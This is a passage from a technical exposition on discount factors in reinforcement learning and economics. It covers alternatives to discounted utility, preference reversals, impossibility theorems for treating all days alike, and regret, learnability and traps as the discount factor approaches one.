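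The postponement problem also shows that an existence theorem of Lattimore and Hutter is too broad as stated. The theorem allows weights with an infinite total, provided that the expected value still to come shrinks to zero for each policy. Without discounting, the postponement problem meets this condition, because every policy collects at most one reward and nothing after it, but the problem has no best policy. The theorem's proof of continuity requires the value still to come to shrink at a common rate for all policies. Weights with a finite total guarantee a common rate when rewards have a common bound, and the bound γ^t is one example. If rewards grow without limit, there may be no common rate.

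An agent with a finite total and a best plan at every step can still fail if it keeps changing its plan. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that always counts the current step and the next one equally and ignores the rest. In the postponement problem, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. One step later it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and so on forever. An agent with γ = 0.9 also waits at step 2, where it compares 0.667 now with 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 for waiting. But at step 3 it compares 0.75 with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and acts, as it planned to from the start. It keeps to its plan because the weight it gives one step relative to another depends only on the number of steps between them, so the comparison comes out the same whenever the agent makes it.

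## Other ways to value an infinite history

In Kosoy and Appel's template, a reward function defines a utility function only once γ has a value. An agent can also value infinite histories without discounting, or without adding up rewards. Each alternative lacks something the discounted sum provides, and several introduce their own parameters. In the examples, the first day is step 0.

### Averages and running totals

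The long-run average of a history is the limit of its average reward over the first n days as n grows. It is 1 for a coin every day and 1/2 for a coin every second day, so it distinguishes two histories whose total rewards are both infinite. It has no parameter. It also treats all days alike, since swapping the rewards of two days leaves the limit unchanged. Boutilier and colleagues list both it and discounting as standard criteria, and note that some researchers think it suits planning problems in AI better than discounting does.

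The drawback is that no finite stretch of a history affects its average. A million empty days followed by a coin every day has an average of 1, the same as a coin every day from the start. Even infinitely many coins can add nothing, since coins on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on have an average of 0, the same as no coins at all. There may also be no best policy, as in Hutter's example of the lazy immortal agent.

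The limit may also fail to exist. Suppose the machine drops a coin on one day, none for two days, coins for four days, none for eight, and so on, doubling the block length each time. At the end of every empty block, exactly a third of the days have had a coin (1 of 3, 5 of 15, 21 of 63). At the end of the coin blocks, the share is 5 of 7, then 21 of 31, and it approaches two thirds. The average therefore never settles on one value. An agent could use the lower of the two levels, called the lower limit, which exists for every history. But the value of two histories combined may then differ from the sum of their values. The opposite history, with coins on exactly the days when this one has none, also has a lower limit of 1/3, but the two combined have a coin every day, which is worth 1, not 2/3.

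Overtaking compares two histories directly by their running totals. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) traces it to work by Atsumi and von Weizsäcker in 1965. One history is at least as good as another if its running total is never behind from some day on, and strictly better if the reverse does not also hold. An extra coin on any day now makes a history better, and swapping two days still makes it neither better nor worse, because the totals agree again once both days have passed.

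Some pairs remain unranked, however. Let one history have rewards 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and another 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ....

| Running total after day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second history | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The lead switches between the two histories every day, so neither overtakes the other. Their long-run averages are equal. The first history has the higher discounted sum for every γ below 1, since its lead (without the factor 1−γ) is 1/2 − γ/(1+γ), which is positive.

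Overtaking also retains some impatience. It ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, ... above 0, 1, 0, 1, ... because the first total is always ahead or level, even though the second history only swaps each odd day with the day after it. Lauwers describes an extension that removes this preference by allowing comparisons at every second day, or every third, and so on. The extension prefers the second history in the table, which is half a coin ahead on every even day, whereas every discounted sum prefers the first.

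Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no assignment of numbers to histories preserves the overtaking ranking. An agent that is unsure which history it will get therefore has no utilities to average, but it can compare expected running totals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses this comparison, counting one policy as at least as good as another if the first policy's expected total, discounted or not, is at least as high from some step on. Without discounting, this still doesn't rank two policies that lead to the histories in the table.

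### Finite horizons and other weights

An agent could add up the first T rewards and ignore the rest. This removes γ but introduces T, which also affects what the agent prefers. In the earlier choice between a coin on each of the first ten days and a coin every day from day 11 on, the first history totals 10 and the second totals T − 10 (for T of at least 10). They tie at T = 20, and the agent prefers the second for any larger T. Lattimore and Hutter add that a fixed lifetime must be known in advance, and that it rules out analyzing what the agent does in the very long run.

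More generally, an agent can give step n any positive weight w(n), as long as the weights have a finite total. Dividing by that total keeps utility between 0 and 1. If two histories agree before step t, their utilities differ by at most the share of the total weight on steps from t on. This share shrinks to zero as t grows, so the earlier proof that a best policy exists still works.

The weights 1/(n+1) do not qualify because their sum is infinite. After the first term, we can group them as 1/2, 1/3 + 1/4, 1/5 + ... + 1/8, and so on, and every group adds up to at least 1/2.

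The weights 1/(n+1)^b qualify if b is greater than 1. We can put the first term in group 0, the next two in group 1, the next four in group 2, and so on. Group k has 2^k terms, each at most 1/2^(kb), so its sum is at most (2^(1−b))^k. These bounds form a geometric series with a ratio below 1, so the total is finite. For b = 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Share of weight remaining | Steps at γ = 0.9 | Steps with weights 1/(n+1)² |
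|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 6 |
| 1% | 44 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 66 | 608 |

The second set of weights discounts rewards more over the first few steps and far less in the distant future. No single value of γ does both.

### The chance of continuing

As the robot that may break down showed, γ can also be read as the chance that a run continues after each step. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, extend this reading to other weights. A reward at step n counts only if the run lasts that long, so the expected total is

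P(run reaches step 0)·r₀ + P(run reaches step 1)·r₁ + P(run reaches step 2)·r₂ + ⋯

Weights that start at 1, never increase and fall to zero can therefore be read as the probabilities that a run of random length reaches each step, and their total is the run's expected length. Under this reading, the problem with the weights 1/(n+1) is that the run has infinite expected length, even though it is certain to end.

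Those weights can arise when the agent does not know its chance of continuing. Suppose that chance is a fixed number p, and the agent considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of reaching step n is then the average of p^n over all p, which is ∫₀¹ p^n dp = 1/(n+1). So a constant risk of unknown size does not produce powers of a single γ. Under the worst-case rule, if p could be anything from 0.9 to 0.99 and rewards are never negative, the lowest p is the worst case for every policy, so the agent acts as if γ were 0.9.

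On this reading, γ is a fact about the environment, and the agent can be wrong about it. Lattimore and Hutter point out that one can then leave discounting out of the utility function and model the risk of stopping as part of the environment. A machine that never stops has no such risk, so its γ has to express a preference.

### Weights that make an agent change its plans

Suppose an agent weights rewards by 1/(n+1)², always counting n from the current day. It can choose a reward of 0.6 on a particular day or a reward of 1 the next day.

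| Days until the smaller reward | Weighted value of 0.6 | Weighted value of 1, a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.0069 | larger |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 0.0400 | larger |
| 2 | 0.0667 | 0.0625 | smaller |
| 0 | 0.6000 | 0.2500 | smaller |

Three days ahead, the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. A day later it changes its mind, although it has learned nothing new. Many people behave similarly. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but prefer 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow.

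The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among weights that depend only on the delay, only geometric ones prevent such reversals. Lattimore and Hutter generalise this to agents whose weights may also change with age. An agent keeps its plans in every environment if and only if its weights at each later time are a constant multiple of its original weights for the remaining steps. Multiplying all the weights by a constant, such as 1−γ, doesn't change any ranking. Otherwise, the relative weight of some pair of days changes over time, and the agent will reverse its choice between suitable rewards on those days.

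If weights depend only on the delay, the weight of tomorrow relative to today must equal the weight of the day after relative to tomorrow, and so on. Each weight is therefore a constant γ times the one before, which is Strotz's result.

An agent can use 1/(n+1)² without reversals if it keeps counting n from the original first day. It then becomes more patient as it ages. On the first day, tomorrow has a quarter of today's weight, and on the hundredth day, tomorrow has 98% of today's weight. An agent that is unsure of the machine's chance of continuing behaves the same way. Once the machine has lasted to step n, its probability of reaching a later step is the original probability of reaching that step divided by the original probability of reaching step n, so all the remaining weights grow by the same factor.

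Small departures from consistent weights do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the resulting regret by the sum of the differences between successive sets of weights, plus a term for the distant future, so rounding errors in γ cannot make a plan much worse. An agent that expects larger preference reversals may gain by giving up some reward to commit itself in advance. Lattimore and Hutter model its choice as a game between its present and future selves.

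*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) develops learning methods for general discount weights that never increase over time. With such weights, the best action depends on the date as well as the situation. Fedus and colleagues had earlier trained agents with weights of the form 1/(1+kt), but their policies ignored the date. Moghimi and colleagues report better results on Atari games when the policy takes the date into account. When the horizon is finite and known, their method finds an optimal policy by working backwards from the last step. For an infinite horizon, they approximate an optimal policy by using the general weights up to a planning horizon and a fixed discount factor γ after that, and they bound the resulting loss.

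In one example, an agent on a grid chooses among six targets at different distances. With γ = 0.8, an agent that maximises expected reward picks the second-nearest target, worth 17.92 against 16 for the nearest. With weights 1/(1+t), it picks the nearest, worth 10 against 8.75.

### Utility without summed rewards

Some goals can be expressed as utility functions without weighting the steps. Let utility be 1 if the agent reaches a goal within 100 steps and 0 otherwise. Only the first 100 steps matter, so this function is continuous and a best policy exists. It has no γ to choose, and the number 100 is part of the goal. Without the deadline, utility is 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and this function is not continuous. If the agent can act only once, and acting at step k succeeds with probability k/(k+1), the postponement problem returns and there is no best policy.

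Boutilier and colleagues observe that goals with deadlines cannot be expressed as rewards for individual states unless the state includes the time. If rewards can depend on the whole history, the agent can get a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal, if it does so by the deadline, and the undiscounted sum of rewards then equals the utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows more generally that, for finite histories, this sum always recovers the utility if the reward for each step is the change in utility from that step.

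U_γ is itself an undiscounted sum of the rewards (1−γ)γ^n r(h:n), so an agent with a discounted utility function doesn't need a separate discount parameter if its rewards include the discounting. A separate parameter, or some other rule, is necessary only when the reward function is fixed beforehand and its rewards don't already shrink over time, as when every coin is worth 1 no matter when it drops.

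### Why no numerical rule treats all days alike

Valuing a finite history by its total reward has two attractive properties. Raising the reward on any day, without lowering it on another, makes the history better, and swapping the rewards of two days leaves its value unchanged. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how far these properties can be preserved when histories are infinite.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, shows that simple postulates about a utility function imply impatience, at least for broad classes of infinite consumption programmes. The postulates include continuity, sensitivity and stationarity. A later version, from 1972, leads all the way to the discounted sum. As Lauwers states it, the result concerns a complete and transitive ranking of bounded sequences that meets five conditions:

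- small changes on every day make only a small difference to the ranking (continuity)
- a change on the first day matters in at least one case (sensitivity)
- trade-offs within the first day or two, and among later days, do not depend on the remaining days (independence)
- removing a shared first day and moving everything else forward a day leaves the ranking the same (stationarity)
- a sequence that is at least as high on every day is at least as good (monotonicity).

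Any such ranking orders histories by the value (1−γ) Σ γ^n u(r_n), where 0 < γ < 1 and u is continuous and nondecreasing. The conditions do not determine γ.

Continuity leads to impatience. If swapping days doesn't change utility, a history with a single coin on day n has the same utility for every n. If every coin adds utility, that utility is higher than the utility of a history with no coins, by a fixed amount. But as n grows, the history matches the empty one for more and more days, so if utility is continuous in the way discounted utility is, the difference must shrink to zero. A continuous utility that increases with every coin must therefore depend on when the coins arrive.

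In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) also considers a weaker kind of continuity, in which two sequences are close only if their rewards are close on every day. A coin on a distant day then never counts as a small change. Even so, according to the theorem Lauwers reports, no complete and transitive ranking of sequences with values from 0 to 1 can be continuous in this sense, respond to every day and be unaffected by swaps. Diamond credits the result to Yaari.

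In 2003 Basu and Mitra dropped continuity and asked only that numbers represent the ranking. This is impossible too, and histories in which each day has either one coin or none are enough to prove it. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, .... For each number x between 0 and 1, let C(x) be the history with a coin on day n exactly when q_n is less than x. Let D(x) be the same history with a coin added on its first empty day. If every coin counts, D(x) has a higher utility than C(x), so there is a gap between the two values.

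Now take a larger number y. We can move the extra coin in D(x) to a day whose fraction lies between x and y. This is a swap, so it leaves the utility unchanged. C(y) has all the coins of the resulting history and infinitely many more, so its utility is higher than that of D(x). The gap for x therefore lies below the gap for y. Every gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps do not overlap, these fractions are all different. But there are uncountably many numbers x and only countably many fractions, so no such utility function can exist.

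| Rule | Gives every history a number | Every extra coin helps | Swapping two days changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum (γ above 0) | yes | yes | no |
| Weights 1/(n+1)² | yes | yes | no |
| First T rewards | yes | no | no |
| Long-run average | no | no | yes |
| Lower limit of the average | yes | no | yes |
| Overtaking | no | yes | yes |

A complete ranking can meet both demands if it need not be continuous or represented by numbers. Svensson proved this in 1980 using the axiom of choice, which guarantees that such a ranking exists but does not provide a way to construct it. Lauwers and Zame later showed that if a ranking ignores swaps of days and places a history higher whenever infinitely many of its days improve, it is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly, so an agent could not use a complete one to make decisions.

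### Is favouring earlier days arbitrary?

Many philosophers and economists have objected that a reward does not matter less just because it comes later. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender quotes Sidgwick and Rawls making this objection, and reports that Frank Ramsey attributed discounting to a weakness of imagination. The objection does not apply to discounting for a real risk of breaking down, which gives later rewards less weight only because they are less likely to be received.

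Lauwers gives an example in which discounting can favour destroying a forest. Successive generations can preserve the forest and get 0.25 each forever. Alternatively, n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each, after which the next n cut as much as they can, get 1 each and leave nothing. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1−γ makes the first plan worth 0.25 and the second worth (1−γ^n)(0.1+γ^n). The second is worth more whenever γ^n is between about 0.22 and 0.68. For every γ above 0.22 some n meets that condition, so greater patience only postpones the destruction. Overtaking and the long-run average both favour preserving the forest.

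Koopmans shared the ethical preference for treating generations alike, but gave it up because it conflicts with the other postulates. In his Nobel lecture he called the resulting neglect of distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." The theorems show that treating generations equally means giving up a numerical utility function, but overtaking can settle cases like the forest without one.

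Kenneth Arrow's stronger reply is that treating generations equally can require the first one to give up almost everything, because any finite sacrifice is worth making for an investment that brings benefits forever. An agent that ranks histories by overtaking would give up a million coins now for an extra thousandth of a coin every day, and would need a billion days to break even. Lauwers answers that Arrow assumes growth never reverses.

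Callender discusses individuals, who wrong nobody else by favouring the present. Someone who can see the same opera this month or next has to choose a date without a reason, so an arbitrary preference about time need not be irrational. Callender also doubts that we can separate time from ageing, uncertainty and changing tastes. A preference free of all three would belong to a creature so unlike us that we could learn little from it about how we should discount.

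Callender mainly argues against the view that rational discounting must be geometric. The best case for this view, he argues, rests on two conditions. Consistency requires that a preference between two dated rewards stays the same as time passes, since others could exploit a reversal. Invariance requires that the preference stays the same if the date of the choice and the dates of both rewards move by the same amount, since no date is special. Together, these conditions imply stationarity, which requires that delaying both rewards equally does not change a choice made today. Given some standard axioms, stationarity makes discounting geometric.

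The weights 1/(n+1)² violate stationarity whether n counts days from the current day or from a fixed first day. Counting from the current day also violates consistency, while counting from a fixed first day violates invariance. Callender thinks violating consistency or invariance can be rational, because people learn and their tastes change, and because exploiting a reversal requires someone who knows when it will happen. Most experiments test only stationarity, so they do not show that people reverse their plans. In a study in rural Nigeria that tested all three conditions, more people violated invariance than either of the other two.

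Someone who accepts geometric discounting still has to choose γ. Lauwers reports that at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, a dollar invested for 200 years must return about 16 dollars to be worthwhile, and at 2.7% it must return about 206 dollars.

### When one discount parameter is not enough

Suppose lever 1 pays a coin with probability 0.3 and then breaks the machine with probability 1%, while lever 2 pays a coin with probability 0.4 and then breaks it with probability 10%. Always pulling lever 1 brings 30 coins on average, and always pulling lever 2 brings 4. To represent the breakdowns by discounting instead of including them in the environment, we need a discount factor of 0.99 after lever 1 and 0.9 after lever 2. With any single factor γ above 0, lever 2 looks better because it pays more each day. Changing the rewards could correct this comparison, but could not make one pull reduce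 the value of the future by 1% and the other by 10%.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that reasonable preferences may have this form even when nothing can break. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with high, middle and low paths, and can jump down but not climb back up. He assigns utilities to seven plans, such as staying on one path or jumping at a certain step. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit his utilities for five of the plans imply utilities of −30 and −20 for the other two, which are wrong and in the wrong order. He proves that the order is wrong for every γ in [0, 1).

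Pitis keeps the axioms of expected utility and adds three more: actions the agent never gets to take do not matter, its plans stay consistent after it acts, and it has a mild form of impatience. The discount factor can then depend on the state and the action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

The discount in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* can also vary from step to step, but it stays between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent has an even chance of two histories, A and B, and must add a step t to the start of one of them. Under the paper's fifth axiom, if the discount for t is 1, the agent does not care which history is delayed, even if it much prefers A to B. If the discount is lower, the agent would rather delay the worse history. A discount of 1 at every step gives plain totals and long-run averages, and a discount that keeps returning to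 0 divides the history into separate episodes.

A fixed γ can still be enough to find the best policy. Pitis proves that, with a fixed γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards makes the highest achievable values match the true utilities of the best policy. Other policies can get the wrong values, as the two plans on the cliff do, which matters if the agent must choose between policies that are not optimal.

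## Letting the discount parameter approach one

Results about learning usually leave γ free and describe what happens as it approaches 1. An agent that doesn't know its environment needs time to learn about it, and can do nearly as well as an agent that knew from the start only if its early mistakes carry little weight. The first 100 steps carry a share 1 − γ^100 of the total weight, so exploring for 100 steps lowers utility by at most that much. This bound is 0.63 at γ = 0.99, which is most of the maximum possible utility, but only 0.01 at γ = 0.9999.

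With a fixed γ, the best policy may be not to explore at all. Suppose lever 2 pays with probability 0.4 every day, while lever 1 either always pays or never pays, and the agent assigns a probability of 1% to "always". A single pull of lever 1 would reveal which is true. Compared with pulling lever 2, this trial gains an average of 0.6 a day forever if lever 1 pays and loses an average of 0.4 on one day if it doesn't. The trial is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.985. At γ = 0.98 the agent never pulls lever 1, even if it would have paid every day. If the agent assigns "always" a probability of only 0.01%, the threshold rises to about 0.99985. Hutter notes that at any γ below 1, an agent that maximises its expected discounted reward can get stuck on the worse lever.

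### Regret and learnability

The regret of a policy π in an environment e is the gap between the best possible expected utility in e and the expected utility of π:

R(π, e, U_γ) = max over π* of E[U_γ | π*, e] − E[U_γ | π, e]

For example, in both of the machines used earlier to illustrate the worst-case rule, lever 2 pays with probability 0.4. Lever 1 pays with probability 0.3 in environment A and 0.7 in environment B. An agent that doesn't know which machine it has could pull lever 1 for N days, keep pulling it if it paid on more than half of those days, and otherwise switch to lever 2 for good. The table shows the regret of this strategy when N = 1/√(1−γ).

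| γ | Days of testing (N) | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.000007 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | practically 0 |

The test length N has to increase as γ rises. An agent that always stopped testing after 10 days would misjudge machine B with probability 0.15, so its regret on that machine would approach 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 rather than zero as γ approached one. But N must also grow more slowly than 1/(1−γ), or the test would keep a fixed share of the total discount weight.

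So the agent needs a family of policies, with one policy π_γ for each γ. A class of environments is learnable if some family has vanishing regret in all of them:

for every e in the class, R(π_γ, e, U_γ) → 0 as γ → 1

Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls this "non-anytime" learnability because the policy may change with γ. A single policy would also work for A and B if it kept retesting lever 1 less and less often, but the definition doesn't require one.

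The definition says only that a good family exists. One way to find one is to choose a prior, which gives each environment a probability, and then use for each γ the policy with the highest expected utility under that prior. Gelb states that if a countable class is learnable, this Bayes-optimal family learns it, provided that the prior gives every environment a positive probability. Agents can still get stuck at a fixed γ. In the example with the 1% probability, the agent tries lever 1 once γ passes 0.985, and above that value its regret is at most 0.4(1−γ).

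### The infra-Bayesian version

Kosoy and Appel carry these definitions over to hypotheses that are, roughly, sets of environments. The regret of π on a hypothesis Θ compares two worst cases:

R(π, Θ, U_γ) = max over π* of (min over e in Θ of E[U_γ | π*, e]) − min over e in Θ of E[U_γ | π, e]

The two minimums may come from different environments. If A and B together form one hypothesis, "always lever 2" has no regret on it, because its worst case is 0.4 and no policy has a better one. This holds even if the machine is really B, where the policy earns 0.3 a day less than it could. If A and B are two separate hypotheses, the same policy has a regret of 0.3 on B, and the agent has to find out which machine it has. The testing family from the table does well either way. At γ = 0.9999 its worst case over the two machines is 0.399, so its regret on the combined hypothesis is 0.001.

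A family of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies has regret that goes to 0 on each hypothesis as γ approaches 1. An infra-Bayes-optimal family of policies maximises, for each γ, the worst-case utility averaged over a prior on the hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel state in Proposition 12 that any infra-Bayes-optimal family for a prior on a learnable family of hypotheses learns that family.

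*Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* shows that if a family of policies learns every hypothesis in a countable set, and each hypothesis has positive prior probability, then the family's average regret over the prior goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. For any small ε, some finite set of these hypotheses has total probability at least 1 − ε. Once γ is close enough to 1, the regret on each hypothesis in this finite set is at most ε. The remaining hypotheses add at most ε to the average, since regret never exceeds 1. The average is therefore at most 2ε.

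The optimal family's average regret can't be higher than the other family's. Average regret is the average of the best achievable values minus the average of the values achieved. The first term is the same for both families, and the optimal family makes the second as large as possible. This argument requires that the value of a mixture of hypotheses be the average of their separate worst-case values, so that Murphy chooses within each hypothesis and can't change the prior.

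Regrets are never negative, so they can't cancel out in the average. A hypothesis with prior probability ζ therefore has a regret of at most the average divided by ζ, which also goes to 0. This bound is looser for unlikely hypotheses, so they can take longer to learn. If the average regret is 0.001, a hypothesis with prior probability 1% could still have a regret of 0.1. The prior must give every hypothesis a positive probability, because there is no bound when ζ is 0. Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves the ordinary version similarly, by showing that a family that fails in one environment has too high an average regret to be optimal.

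If the real environment belongs to one of the hypotheses, it is at least as good for the agent as the worst case in that set. In the limit, the agent therefore gets at least the best utility it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start that the hypothesis was true, even if it never identifies the exact environment.

### Heaven, hell and traps

Some pairs of environments are not learnable. Gelb uses an example, taken from a book by Hutter, where the first action determines all later rewards. In the first environment, going left leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step forever, and going right leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. The second environment reverses the two directions.

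Suppose a policy goes left first with probability p. Its regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1 at every γ, so they can't both go to 0 as γ approaches 1. The agent learns which environment it is in as soon as it sees its first reward, but by then it can't use the information. With a prior of 0.4 on the first environment and 0.6 on the second, its best choice is to go right, which gives an average regret of 0.4 no matter how patient it is.

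Each environment is learnable on its own, by a policy that goes left for one and right for the other. The pair would also become learnable if the agent had a third action that only revealed which environment it was in. By taking that action first, the agent would lose one day in heaven, which is worth 1 − γ. So a learnable class may include environments where irreversible mistakes are possible, as long as the agent can find out about them before making them.

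A trap is a situation that keeps regret above some fixed positive number as γ approaches 1, whatever the agent does after entering it. Hell is an extreme case. A pull that permanently lowered a lever's chance of giving a reward from 0.40 to 0.39 would also be a trap if the agent had no better lever, with a regret of about 0.01. A hell that lasted a million days would not be a trap. Its regret would be close to its maximum at γ = 0.9999, but only about 0.01 at γ = 0.99999999.

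When both losses are multiplied by 1−γ, the first tends to 0 and the second to a positive limit as γ approaches 1. Without this factor, both losses grow, but only the second grows without bound.

| Loss | With the factor, γ = 0.99 | With the factor, γ = 0.9999 | Without the factor, γ = 0.99 | Without the factor, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of 1 on each of the first 100 days | 0.63 | 0.01 | 63 | 99.5 |
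| A reward of 1 every day forever | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Without the factor 1−γ, the regret of being in hell is 1/(1−γ), while 100 lost days never add more than 100 to regret. Regret then can't be expected to go to 0, because even one wasted day adds 1. The equivalent requirement is that regret grow more slowly than 1/(1−γ). For agents scored by total reward over time, regret must grow more slowly than the number of steps. Leike reports that this is impossible in general environments, but possible in ones where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

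Many learning results therefore assume that there are no traps. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies traps as the difficulty in active learning, at least for countable classes. It describes ergodic environments, in which the agent can get back to every state from any history, as a well-studied class without traps. This assumption is strong. Hutter points out that the real world isn't ergodic, since someone who loses an arm can't get it back.

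Another response is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current position. Roughly, an agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy from the current step onward approaches the best value available from there. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) concedes that an agent that walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal by this standard, because no policy could do better once it is there. Leike adds that such an agent has to explore every trap, in case it contains hidden treasure. Regret measured from the first step still counts the loss from entering the hell, so it seems to me the better standard for an agent whose mistakes can be permanent.

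An agent can also ask for help. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) lets the algorithm occasionally delegate an action to an external advisor, and derives a regret bound that allows traps without dividing time into episodes. In the heaven-and-hell pair, an advisor who knew which action leads to heaven could take the first action. The analysis covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the algorithm's parameters depend on the intended γ.

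### Discounted value and the long-run average

As γ approaches 1, the weights on any two given days become nearly equal, so one might expect the discounted value of a history to approach its long-run average reward. It does whenever the average exists. Let a_n be the average reward over steps 0 to n. The discounted value is then a weighted average of these running averages:

U_γ = Σ (1−γ)² (n+1) γ^n a_n, with n running from 0 to infinity

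To check this, write (n+1)a_n as the sum of the rewards up to step n. The reward at step k then appears in every term from n = k on, so its total weight is (1−γ)² (γ^k + γ^(k+1) + ...) = (1−γ)γ^k, which is its weight in U_γ. As γ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed number of early averages goes to 0, so if the averages converge, U_γ converges to the same value. For a reward of one coin every second day, starting on the first, U_γ is 1/(1+γ), which is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5025 at γ = 0.99, and the long-run average is 1/2. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, credits the result to Frobenius (1880).

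Conversely, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discounted value has a limit as γ approaches 1, the running average has the same limit. This is the Hardy–Littlewood theorem, and *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) takes it as a starting point. So either both limits exist and are equal, or neither exists. If neither exists, the discounted value keeps moving as γ approaches 1, over a range that lies within the range of the running average and may be narrower.

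| Days with a coin | Running average keeps moving between | Discounted value keeps moving between |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... days, starting with a coin | 1/3 and 2/3 | about 0.497 and 0.503 |
| All days except those from k! up to 2·k! − 1, for each k | 1/2 and 1 | 3/4 and 1 |
| Alternating blocks of 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, ... days, starting without a coin | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

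The last two rows are examples by Bishop and colleagues. In the final row, an agent that became steadily more patient would alternate forever between finding the same history nearly worthless and finding it nearly perfect.

Even in a simple environment where the agent may take or leave a coin each day, a policy that counts the days can produce any of these histories. Bishop and colleagues report that in environments with finitely many states, the two limits agree for every policy that depends only on the current state, and the best achievable values also agree. Both statements can fail when there are infinitely many states. That case matters here because an environment that depends on the whole past may need a separate state for every finite history.

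Hutter compares the long-run average reward with the limit of the discounted value as the agent gets older and the discount weights stay fixed. The value on day k is the weighted sum of the rewards from day k on, divided by the sum of their weights. With a fixed γ, this value may not converge. If the agent receives a coin every second day and γ = 0.9, the value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever, although the long-run average is 1/2. Hutter proves that for any rewards between 0 and 1, and any positive weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the two limits are equal if both exist.

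Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how the effective horizon changes with age. Roughly speaking, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the existence of the average guarantees that the discounted value converges. If it grows at most in proportion to age, convergence of the discounted value guarantees that the average exists. A fixed γ has a constant horizon, so it gives only the second guarantee. The weights 1/(n+1)² have a horizon proportional to age, so they give both. With weights that shrink more slowly, like 1/(n (log n)²), the discounted value of the doubling blocks can converge to 1/2 even though their average never converges.

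The condition that weights never increase is necessary. If there were a coin every other day and only those days had zero weight, the discounted value would be 0 but the average would be 1/2.

### At a particular γ, and at γ = 1

Learnability gives no guarantee at any particular γ. A family that pulled the worst lever for every γ up to 0.999999 and played perfectly above that would still count as learning. Regret also doesn't have to shrink at the same rate in all environments. Suppose lever 2 pays with probability 0.4, and on machine k lever 1 pays nothing for its first k pulls and then pays every time. An agent that tries lever 1 for 1/√(1−γ) pulls before giving up on it learns all of these machines. But at γ = 0.9999 it gives up after 100 pulls, so its regret on machine 101 is about 0.59. At every higher γ, it still gives up just too soon on some machine.

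Someone who has to run an agent at a known γ needs a regret bound, an upper limit on the regret at that γ, such as Kosoy's bound for agents with an advisor. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory articles, covers known bounds for an infra-Bayesian generalisation of environments with states. It also studies repeated versions of puzzles in which a predictor acts on a forecast of the agent's choice. Repetition lets the agent learn, whereas a puzzle it met only once could be as final as the choice between heaven and hell.

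Setting γ = 1 differs from taking the limit as γ approaches 1, because at γ = 1 the formula for U_γ multiplies 0 by a sum that may be infinite. Replacing the formula with the long-run average gives many histories a definite value, but it loses information that every γ below 1 retains. *LP Based Upper and Lower Bounds for Cesàro and Abel Limits* (2020) notes that a fixed discount can be very insensitive to long-term effects. But at any γ below 1, wasted early days still lower utility, so a best policy avoids them, whereas an agent that maximises the average has no reason to avoid them.

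As γ approaches one, the best policies can also approach a bad one. In a variant of the postponement problem, acting at step k gives a reward of k/(k+1) at that step and every later step, instead of only once. The value of acting at step k is then γ^k · k/(k+1).

| γ | Best steps to act (tied) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9 and 10 | 0.822 |
| 0.9999 | 99 and 100 | 0.980 |
| 0.999999 | 999 and 1,000 | 0.998 |

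As γ approaches 1, the optimal value approaches 1, but the best step at which to act gets later without bound. The optimal policies therefore converge to "never act", which has value 0 for every γ. The long-run average has no best policy here, since acting later always gives a higher average. Hutter warns that the limit policy can perform very poorly and suggests either fixing some γ below 1 in advance ("but how?", Hutter adds) or considering higher-order terms, which can separate policies whose values are equal in the limit.

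## Rewards with no upper limit

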